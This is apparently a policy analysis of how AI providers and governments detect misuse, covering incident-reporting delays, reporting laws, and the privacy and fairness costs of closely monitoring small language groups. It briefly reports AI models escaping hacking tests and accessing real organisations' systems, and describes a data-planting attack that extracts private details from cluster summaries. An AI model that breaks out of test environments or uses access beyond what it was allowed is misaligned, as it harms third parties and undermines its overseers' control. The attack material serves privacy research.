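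Another possible explanation is that attackers had little chance to use the new models. This may be enough to explain the case of Mythos, since only vetted organisations could get it and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it. Fable was on general sale, but Anthropic withdrew it on the evening of June 12, three days after launch, following US government intervention, and restored it on July 1, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). It was therefore available for about 66 of the 274 days that the report covers. Many attackers may also have been satisfied with the models they already had.

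The third is that misuse occurred and Anthropic had not found it by the end of August. Suppose new operations began on Fable at a steady rate from July 1 and investigators needed 45 days to find each one. By August 31, they would have found only those that started in the first 17 days, about a quarter of the total. The earlier campaign against Vietnam ran for nine months, so 45 days is not a pessimistic assumption.

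Anthropic's testing shows how a company can miss something in records it already has. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked real systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). By September it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). These were failures of testing, not misuse by customers, but Anthropic could see everything that happened in the tests and only checked after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

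The published evidence fits a mixture of all three explanations. Limited access explains most of the lack of reported misuse for Mythos, and safeguards probably explain some of it for Fable, but two months is too short to rule out undetected misuse. Anthropic could learn more by checking whether the attackers it caught on older models had also tried Fable. If many had tried and been refused, the safeguards were working. If hardly any had tried, the lack of reports probably reflects what attackers wanted or could reach, and misuse could appear when that changes.

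## What can governments and public incident reports add, and how late are they?

A provider can miss misuse in its own records, and it rarely learns what happened to the victims. Governments, journalists and members of the public see more of the harm, and some of them record it in incident reports. These reports tend to come late because somebody must first be harmed, realise that AI played a part and tell an organisation that keeps records. Health agencies have a simple method for finding which of these steps takes longest.

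### Where the days go

Public health researchers proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it begins, one day to notify an authority that can act, and seven more days to complete the early response. That response has up to seven parts, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public. An outbreak meets the target only if all three stages are on time.

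*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied it to events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025.

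| Stage | Target | Five countries: median | Five countries: on time | Thailand: median | Thailand: on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 54% | 0 days | 85% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 71% | 0 days | 73% |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 49% | 2 days | 83% |
| All three | | | 27% | | 50% |

Some delays were much longer than these medians. One event in the five countries took 157 days to detect, and the median for diseases carried by insects and ticks was 38 days. Officials chose which events to study, so the results may not be typical.

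Thailand recorded 1,435 events, but the 50% figure covers only the 827 with complete dates, of which 410 met the target. If every event with missing dates had failed, the share would be 29%. Hotels had the worst records, with complete dates for only seven of 39 events. One of those seven met the target, although the paper's abstract says none did. Part of the problem may be that some guests fall ill after going home.

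A monitoring system can be late half the time even if each of its three stages is usually on time. In Thailand, 85%, 73% and 83% of events were on time at the three stages, but half of the events were late at one or more of them. We should expect this if delays at different stages are unrelated, since 85% × 73% × 83% is about 52%.

The causes of delay differ by stage. In the five countries, detection was most often hindered because health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often stalled in district or state offices. In one Thai camp, aid workers knew about an outbreak of diarrhoea but used the wrong channels to tell local health staff. Officials fixed this with a new procedure for sharing data.

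Thailand also provides some evidence on legal deadlines. Its law requires a report within three hours for 13 especially dangerous diseases. Staff notified the authorities within a day in 90% of events involving dangerous or emerging diseases, compared with 73% of all events. But they detected only 71% of these events within a week, compared with 85% overall, and a deadline can speed up reporting only once staff know they have something to report. The diseases differ in other ways too, so the law may not be the only reason for the faster notification.

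### The dates an AI report would need

Companies could use the same method if their reports recorded four dates.

| Date | In an outbreak | In a report of AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The first patient develops symptoms, or cases of a familiar disease rise above a set level | The first conversation shows the pattern, or a familiar pattern rises above a set level |
| Detection | Anyone first records the event | A reviewer, detector, victim or journalist first records the misuse |
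| Notification | A responsible health authority first hears of it | Someone who can ban the accounts or change the model first hears of it |
| Response | All the necessary early actions are complete | The provider has banned the accounts, fixed the safeguard, tested the fix and warned others at risk |

The interval from emergence to detection is longer than a detector's own lag, because it includes any time when nobody was looking.

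Earlier cases went wrong at different stages. The main problem was probably detection in the campaign against Vietnam, notification in the case of the boy in San Diego, and response in the case of Grok. A manager could not tell from a single figure for delay whether to buy a better detector, change the reporting procedure or make someone responsible for acting.

The European Commission's reporting templates ask for the dates when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission does not formally define these dates. An incident could "end" when the company fixes the system or when the harm stops, which may be months apart. The paper also discusses asking reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This would be especially useful for dating the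 emergence of a new form of misuse, because a company that keeps conversations for 30 days may be able to say only that a pattern began on or before a certain day.

A company could meet the 7-1-7 target and still be slower than some attackers. In the 15 days the target allows, a pattern that doubles weekly grows more than fourfold. The criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies needed only four days. The target is better suited to frauds and propaganda that spread over weeks.

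### How well do news stories track incidents?

Most public records of AI harm come from the news. The AI Incident Database collects stories about harm involving AI and groups them by event. In October 2025 it held 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents. Abraham and colleagues used it to measure the time between an incident and a report of it. The mean delay was 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, and the median was one day for deepfakes after 2021.

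These two figures exaggerate the difference, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot while barely changing a median. If nine incidents take 17 days each and a tenth takes just over four years, the mean is 170 days but the median is 17. The curve the researchers fitted to the vehicle delays also has a median of about 17 days.

The one-day delay for deepfakes covers only incidents that reached the news, so it doesn't show that deepfakes in general are detected early. A fake video of a politician is public as soon as someone posts it, but a phone scam that uses a cloned voice to deceive a pensioner may never make the news, in which case its delay can't be measured.

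California makes it possible to check the database against something better. Companies that test self-driving vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues sorted 85 months into phases such as "rapid expansion", once using the news-based incidents and once using the mandatory reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a comparison achieves:

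(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news was almost useless for predicting which phase the mandatory records would show.

Late reporting does not explain the mismatch, since shifting the news-based series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation. The news missed most collisions. In 46 of the 85 months, the database had no incidents while California had at least one collision every month, so the two could not have agreed. In the other 39 months, they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

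The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which covers other places and includes cars with a human driver in charge. But the database can also show the wrong trend. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero in the official records, while the news-based measure rose slightly because journalists were writing about the suspension.

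Incident databases can also influence the news they collect. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and called the blog post a study. If the database's editors then treated such an article as new evidence, they would be counting their own work twice.

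News reports are more useful when someone reads them as descriptions of cases than when someone counts them. The researchers read the vehicle stories, ignoring the counts, and identified when Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped. They conclude that experts could judge the state of a risk this way. That is plausible, but the researchers already knew the industry's history and did not test whether an independent panel could do the same. One detailed story can be enough to identify a new form of misuse, as with the Kenyan articles about Grok, but a monthly total of such stories is a poor guide to whether the misuse is spreading.

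### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

The most recent months in any incident database appear to have fewer incidents than they did because many reports have not yet arrived. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which means using the reports received so far to estimate how many events have already happened.

Suppose past records show that 40% of incidents reach a database by the end of the following month, 70% a month later and 90% a month after that. In December the database shows this:

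| Month of incident | Reports so far | Share that has normally arrived by now | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| September | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| October | 12 | 40% | 30 |

The number of incidents has not changed once each count is divided by the share of reports that has normally arrived by that point, although the raw counts fall by more than half.

The estimate for October is much less certain than the one for August. With only 12 reports so far, the final count could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 47. Nowcasting also covers only incidents that somebody will eventually report. If victims report one fraud in ten, the 30 incidents imply 300 in total, and the other 270 will never be reported.

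The method fails when the delay changes. Suppose a new law makes companies report faster, so that 80% of incidents arrive in the first month instead of 40%. The database then receives 24 reports of the same 30 incidents in that month. An analyst who still divides by 40% gets 60 and concludes that incidents have doubled. If a newspaper dismisses the reporter who covered AI fraud, the estimate will be too low instead, and a growing problem can look stable.

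Abraham and colleagues assumed a fixed spread of delays and left delays that vary over time for future work. Estimating the delays from recent months only would partly address this, since the estimate would follow changes sooner, but it would rest on fewer reports. Neither version helps much with the first few cases of a new pattern, because there are no past delays to learn from. If nobody has reported the pattern yet, the estimate is zero, because the method only scales up the number of existing reports.

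### More harm or more use?

Incident counts can also rise because more people are using AI. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 self-driving incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile seemed to fall, although the change in the rate was small enough to be chance. Abraham and colleagues warn that some of the incidents happened outside California, so this rate is an overestimate.

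Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a procedure for separating harm from use. An analyst first specifies the subjects, their opportunity for harm and a period, and asks how many harmful events happen. For the invented rental fraud, the question might be "Among requests for property advertisements in Polish, how many each month are for flats that do not exist?" The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure (the opportunity for harm) in two successive periods.

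The problem falls into one of four categories, depending on how exposure and harm per use change. The table uses invented figures and starts from 100 cases in 10 million uses, or 10 per million.

| Category | Uses in the second period | Cases | Cases per million uses | Suggested reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 20 million | 300 | 15 | Act urgently |
| Mitigating | 20 million | 150 | 7.5 | Keep monitoring, since safeguards seem to work |
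| Concentrating | 5 million | 75 | 15 | Protect the group still at risk |
| Receding | 5 million | 25 | 5 | Continue as before |

Someone who looked only at the number of cases would misjudge two of the four examples. Cases rise by half in the "mitigating" example even though each use has become safer, and they fall by a quarter in the "concentrating" example even though each use has become more dangerous.

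Analysts rarely have good usage figures, so the framework ranks the evidence. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert estimates. If the expert estimates span more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should decline to classify the problem. This rule is sensible because a category based on a guess could easily lead a government to relax.

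The framework's own example shows how heavily the harm figures can depend on a few entries. It estimates how often chatbots respond badly to people who seek help with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the 12 entries were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase came from three composite entries. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so part of the increase may reflect what a company decided to publish in 2025.

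Dividing by use does not correct for changes in reporting either. If use and harm stay the same but journalists report twice as many of the incidents, harm per use appears to double. Mengesha and colleagues accept this limitation and compare trends because a steady bias cancels out, but media interest in AI has not been steady. They also note that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. This makes the databases weakest for less widely spoken languages, where a provider's own detectors are often weak too.

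AI companies could solve much of the exposure problem by publishing monthly totals of conversations by product, country and language. Nobody could learn anything about individual users of a widely spoken language from these totals, although companies would need to take more care with totals for very small groups.

### What companies must report

Mandatory reports should be more complete than news stories. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

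| Law | Status | Deadline | Does misuse by users count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Apparently, if it leads to serious harm |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Main rules for these systems postponed by 16 months | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Apparently, if it leads to serious harm |
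| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only in extreme cases |

The EU defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers results that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so it seems to include harm that a user intended. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reprints the part of the law that contains the phrase "without undue delay". Companies that break the rules for general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

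The high-risk rules, which cover AI in sensitive uses, have been postponed (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for one of the duties. The separate reporting duty may have little practical effect until then.

California lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: injury or death after someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, injury or death after developers lose control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. User misuse would count mainly if it caused a catastrophe.

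New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Sources disagree about whether China has mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists both China and the EU as having adopted it by July 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues omit China from their May 2026 list.

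None of these laws would have required a report about thirty accounts advertising flats that don't exist. California's law also wouldn't have covered the Kenyan complaints about Grok, because the pictures fit none of the law's four categories. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first purpose of reporting on high-risk systems, but the duty to report begins only after serious harm, by which time a pattern may no longer be new.

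Reports of near misses would come sooner, and aviation and other dangerous industries collect them routinely. The main objection is the workload. If a company had to report every fraudulent request that its safeguards blocked, regulators would receive thousands of reports about familiar tricks and might overlook a new one. Requiring companies to report each new pattern only once, with its four dates, would avoid most of this, but it would still depend on each company's judgement of what is new.

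Enforcement has started in Europe, but so far it has concerned AI systems that misbehave, not users who misuse them. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident in which its models broke out of a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required this report but may not cover similar incidents in future. Uuk reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Commission probably hadn't received a report of every incident, since it had to ask for the number.

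In November 2026, a California state report recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent safety testing and letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

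### Who sees what

Even complete reports from AI companies would leave out much of the harm. Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single organisation can see every sign of an incident. They cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents were technical failures, and deliberate misuse is probably harder to detect automatically.

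| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests, answers and linked accounts | Whether anyone sent the text or lost money |
| Social network | Fake accounts and how far their posts travel | Which model wrote the posts |
| Bank | Payments, and accounts that collect money from many victims | The messages that persuaded the victims |
| Police | Complaints, suspects and seized devices | Victims who do not complain |
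| Hospital | Injuries, and what patients say caused them | The conversation behind an injury |
| Victims' hotline | New scripts and threats, in the callers' own language | Who is responsible |
| National cyber-response team | Malicious files and the networks they reached | Most of the attacker's requests to a model |

Hotlines and users' complaints to providers both look especially useful for detecting misuse in less-used languages. Cyber-response teams have already proved useful. Ukraine's team, for example, found malware that queried a language model.

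Combining weak signals can reveal a pattern that each organisation would dismiss. Suppose a new pension fraud raises weekly complaints as follows, and each organisation raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal:

| | Normal week | This week | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 29 | about 33 |
| Police | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Hotline | 16 | 24 | 28 |
| All three together | 45 | 68 | about 65 |

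None of the three would raise an alarm alone, but their combined total exceeds the alarm threshold. An AI provider that learned of this could search its stored conversations for the fraud's wording, find the accounts behind it and tell the bank what the next messages will probably say.

The new reporting laws do little to bring about such exchanges. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU law go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The state's Office of Emergency Services sends its own report to the legislature and the governor, but other AI companies would not see the original incident reports. A company may be more candid if its customers and attackers cannot read its report, but a second company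 may then have to discover the same misuse for itself.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how California sorts the incident information it receives among the choices that will shape its system for years. The state could usefully send other providers a short warning with the pattern, the date of its first known case and the signs to search for, while keeping the reporting company's name and the users' conversations confidential. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about a returning offender worked much like this, but it depended on one company deciding to help a competitor.

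Agencies that pool their figures also have to avoid counting the same victim more than once, since one person may report a fraud to a hotline, a bank and the police. If ten of the 23 extra complaints in the example were repeats, the total would be 58, which would not trigger an alarm. The organisations could find many repeats without exchanging victims' names by comparing the bank account or telephone number that the fraudster used.

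## What does close monitoring of small groups cost in privacy and fairness?

A common way to protect users' privacy is to discard any cluster of conversations that is too small to hide the people in it. A new misuse pattern starts as a cluster this small, so the rule also hides it from monitors.

### What a minimum size costs

In research on ordinary use, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. This protects small groups as well as individuals. Tamkin and colleagues count a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as small enough to need protection.

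Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations in a week's data, and a pattern starts with one conversation a week and doubles weekly. It passes the minimum after about 40 days. Doubling the minimum adds a week. If the company analyses only a tenth of its conversations, the pattern has to reach 500 a week, which takes about 63 days. If the rule also requires 50 accounts, the thirty accounts that advertised nonexistent flats would never form a cluster of their own, however many advertisements they wrote.

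Anthropic's safety team avoids this delay by using what the company's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls "a different version of Clio", which keeps small clusters and lets the team trace them to accounts. This version also skips the final step, in which a model removes clusters that contain private information.

This gives up protection that Anthropic has measured. In a test of the research version on 5,000 conversations, a model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. In the safety version, users' privacy depends on Anthropic's access rules and on staff following them, and outsiders can't easily check either.

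Misleading descriptions also matter more in safety work than in research. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Clio's instructions favour descriptions that name a harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Such a description distorts a statistic in a research study, but if safety runs have the same tendency, it could give staff a reason to open an innocent person's conversations.

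Research runs can still produce leads. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company gives its safety team clusters that reveal rule violations, but not the underlying conversations. It plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies, so new patterns would take longer to appear in them. It also withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards from the three outside research groups in its 2026 pilot. Withholding them was sensible, but those descriptions were probably among the most likely to reveal a new technique.

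### Do cluster descriptions leak personal information?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether someone who sees only cluster descriptions could learn about individuals. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique text in 3,000 artificial conversations. Of the 54 resulting clusters, 52 contained planted text. When the cluster summaries quoted examples from the conversations, the summaries of 50 of those 52 clusters exposed some of the planted text.

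Mehta then removed clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and had a program mask anything that looked like personal details. The leaks fell to zero, but 22 of the 54 clusters disappeared. Those clusters had contained only about 7% of the planted text, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. Losing them would hardly affect a study of general use, but they are the clusters that someone looking for new misuse would want to read first.

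The minimum cluster size may not have been necessary. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, and the masking program had rules written to match the planted text, so masking alone might have stopped every leak. If masking is enough in practice, a company could keep its small clusters, but real personal details are less predictable than planted ones. "The only dentist in the village", for example, identifies someone without a name or number. Clio writes its own descriptions instead of quoting users, so the 50 leaks do not show how often Clio would leak.

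*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio against an attack. The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, can add conversations to the data, and wants to learn the person's illness from the published descriptions. The test data combined 100 artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection.

When Alibaba's Qwen models ran the system, the attacker could confidently learn the illness in up to 65% of cases. With Claude models, which Clio uses, the figure was 17%. The attacker was right in all of those cases, whereas guessing from the known facts alone would have been right about 24% of the time. With 100,000 real conversations, the attack on Claude succeeded in only 2% of cases, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

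Across four families of models, the attack exposed an illness in 163 clusters, and Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of them. The check often gave these clusters the best possible privacy rating, on the grounds that age, gender and common symptoms don't identify anyone, although the combination sometimes does.

Annamalai and colleagues had more success with differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much any one conversation can affect the published result. They tested *Urania* (2025), a system that uses differential privacy and publishes only keywords that several conversations share. Even at a loose privacy setting, the attacker's confident answers were right only 48% of the time with Claude models, down from 100%. However, the descriptions became less useful. Hiding the effect of any one conversation also tends to hide patterns that appear in only a few.

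Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical. It had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from its pilot data, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attackers who add conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to attempt the attack.

The risk depends heavily on the share of conversations sampled. Each study in the pilot used about 250,000 conversations. If a service has ten million conversations a day and a sample of that size covers a month, a given conversation has about a one in 1,200 chance of being included. An attacker would need to plant roughly 60,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the victim's conversation would probably still be missing. But if the company analyses every conversation in one small language, the sample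 is certain to include both the victim's conversation and the attacker's. A company should therefore be much more careful about publishing descriptions from a sentinel site than from a random sample of all traffic.

### Equal error rates, unequal scrutiny

Close monitoring also affects people whose conversations never appear in published results. Suppose a company makes one small language a sentinel site and screens the same number of conversations in it as in English. Its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations in each language, and a reviewer reads every flagged conversation.

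| | English | Sentinel language |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations per month | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Conversations screened | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a reviewer reads an innocent user's conversation within a month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The same chance within a year | 0.1% | 11% |

An innocent speaker of the smaller language is about 100 times as likely as an innocent speaker of the larger one to have a stranger read their conversation, even though a test of the detector alone would show no unfairness. If the detector is weaker in the smaller language and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, their chance of this happening within a year rises to 45%.

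The results can also make the group look worse than it is. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 shows misuse in each language and the detector catches half of these. The company finds five cases in each language, which is 100 times as many per user in the sentinel language. A manager who compared bans per user would conclude that its speakers were unusually dishonest. Dividing bans by the number of conversations screened, rather than the number of users, would correct this.

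Tools meant to protect privacy may work less well for the same people. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that masks personal details in text. TokenFeed's *OpenAI builds a tool to hide your data from tools like OpenAI* reports that it is less reliable in languages other than English and misses uncommon or regional names. Mehta raises the concern that people who learn their language is closely monitored may also stop asking for help with mental health, domestic violence and immigration.

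### The case for watching small groups

Forgoing close monitoring of small groups also has a drawback, because misuse in them can become more common before anyone finds it. Suppose the same company treats everyone equally by screening 1% of conversations in each language, or 100,000 in English and 1,000 in the smaller one. By the sampling formula, a fraud in the smaller language could be 100 times as common when the company finds it as a fraud in English would be. If the fraud doubles weekly, the company would find it about 46 days later.

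That delay would mostly harm speakers of the language, since fraudsters usually write in a language their targets can read. The women in Kenya and Nigeria who complained about Grok wanted X to be more attentive.

When groups differ this much in size, a company cannot give them equal scrutiny and equal protection at the same time. Closer monitoring is easier to justify when the people monitored are also the likely victims. But the hacking campaign against Vietnam was mainly in Chinese, so monitoring Chinese more closely would have subjected many innocent Chinese speakers to scrutiny to protect people in Vietnam. The company could narrow the site to security-related work in Chinese, which would affect far fewer people.

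A company could also consult the group it would monitor. Anthropic consulted civil society organisations while developing Clio, and Tamkin and colleagues say this led to broader testing across languages. Speakers of a language could say which frauds worry them and whether they would accept closer monitoring to stop those frauds, although no organisation can speak for everyone.

### What the law allows

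In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. Federal law does restrict a company's access to its users' communications, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists several exceptions, including user consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the company's own rights and property. A company can therefore probably monitor one language more closely than another, although critics often question whether accepting a privacy policy amounts to consent.

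Government involvement changes the legal position. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. Courts have upheld the law largely for that reason. OpenAI keeps for manual review any images its systems flag as possible abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention. If a law ordered AI companies to search conversations in a particular language, courts might well treat the companies as agents of the government and apply the Fourth Amendment.

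A duty to report without a duty to search can discourage companies from looking, since they only have to report what they find. An alternative is to require companies to keep records. The Supreme Court upheld such a duty for banks in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But chatbot conversations can be far more intimate than bank records, and since 2018 the Court has given more protection to revealing digital data.

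De Mello Barreto suggests that mandatory monitoring could scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, with deletion deadlines and independent oversight. This would protect users, but it would also rule out searching for patterns that nobody has defined. Under such a law, finding new kinds of misuse would still depend on voluntary efforts by companies.

European law further limits the company's own monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. If a company relies on its "legitimate interests", it must show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' interests do not outweigh it. Screening every conversation in a language is hard to defend if screening a tenth of them would be enough. A person's language can also hint at their ethnic origin, and the GDPR protects data about ethnic origin more strictly.

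Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Under draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, data is anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link it to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. Cluster descriptions might qualify, but the results of a safety run cannot, because they link to accounts.

In the EU, as in the United States, monitoring raises further questions if a government orders it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments generally cannot make telecom companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. It allowed such orders for particular groups or areas if governments have objective, non-discriminatory reasons and set a time limit. These conditions would suit a sentinel site well, though the ruling was not about chatbots.

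### Comparing the remedies

The table applies four remedies to the sentinel language in the earlier example, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations.

| Remedy | Innocent speakers a reviewer could identify within a year | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | None |
| Hide the account until a second check agrees | 0.1% | About one day slower |
| Limit the site to three months a year | 3% | No close monitoring for nine months |
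| Outside audit | 11%, unless the audit leads to changes | None |
| Published counts by language | 11%, unless the counts lead to changes | None |

Hiding the account looks best by a wide margin. The company would replace each account's name with a code and reveal the name only if a second detector also flagged the conversation. The figures are based on the same second detector as in the earlier two-stage example. If that detector also had trouble with local slang, the benefit would be much smaller. Investigators could still see that thirty coded accounts shared a payment card. But the code would not protect people who put their own names in the conversation, so the company would also have to mask personal details.

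An OpenAI system already gives some business customers stronger protection than this by showing staff only an alert's category and severity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so a pensioner who uses the free version can't keep conversations from OpenAI's reviewers the way a bank can. Hiding content also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals among the challenges for such systems. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant content if they want to contest a decision.

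A time limit protects people less, but it means the company has to justify each renewal. The company could keep monitoring a site that had revealed new patterns and stop monitoring one that had produced only false alarms. OpenAI has a comparable rule for individual business customers. It can withdraw zero retention from a customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. It must tell the customer in writing first, which is fair to a business that has done nothing wrong but also gives warning to any that has.

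Audits and published counts would let outsiders check whether the other remedies work, though they would not protect anyone directly. The Imperial College audit covered data that Anthropic was about to publish, not its safety runs. An auditor of safety runs could use the log, which records each time a reviewer opens a conversation, to find out how often staff read conversations in each language and how often they found misuse.

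The company could then publish, for each language, how many conversations it screened, how many its staff read, how many accounts it banned and how many bans it reversed. For languages with very few users, even these counts could reveal something about a person. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, which lets a reader work out that the one remaining user was highly frustrated. Combining the counts for several small languages, or publishing yearly instead of monthly, would reduce this risk.

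## How should labs and governments place their monitoring when attackers adapt?

A company that has chosen its sentinel sites must still decide how much of its daily sample to draw from them. Because the sample size is fixed, checking more conversations in one language means checking fewer everywhere else. The best split depends on where new patterns of misuse start and whether the people behind them notice the monitoring and move.

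### Dividing up the sample

Suppose a company can check 100,000 conversations a day and is worried about a language that makes up 0.5% of its traffic. A random sample of all traffic would include about 500 conversations in that language. If the company instead reserves 10,000 checks for the language and draws the other 90,000 conversations from all traffic, it checks about 10,450 in that language, or about 21 times as many.

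Under the first-detection formula, each doubling of the sample brings detection forward by the time the pattern takes to double. If a pattern doubles every seven days and exists only in that language, the company finds it about 31 days sooner. The sample covering patterns elsewhere is now a tenth smaller, which delays their detection by about a day.

The table compares this quota with others, for languages that each have 0.5% of traffic. The last column shows what share of new patterns must be confined to the reserved languages for the average detection date to move earlier.

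| Reserved each day | Checked in each reserved language | Patterns confined to one of them | Patterns elsewhere | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for one language | 1,495 | 11 days sooner | 2½ hours later | 0.9% |
| 10,000 for one language | 10,450 | 31 days sooner | 1 day later | 3% |
| 5,000 for each of six | 5,350 | 24 days sooner | 3.6 days later | 13% |
| 5,000 for each of 18 | 5,050 | 23 days sooner | 23 days later | 50% |

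The six languages make up only 3% of traffic, so the quotas would be worthwhile only if these languages accounted for more than four times that share of new misuse patterns. If the quotas covered 18 languages, the company would be assuming that half of all new misuse starts in 9% of its traffic.

The first few samples in a language are by far the most valuable. A quota of 1,000 brings detection forward by 11 days, and multiplying it by ten gains only another 20. To make the average detection date as early as possible, monitors should give each language a share of the sample equal to the share of new patterns confined to it. If a tenth of new patterns appear only in one language, that language should get a tenth of the sample. A language needs no quota if its share of new patterns is no larger than its share of traffic.

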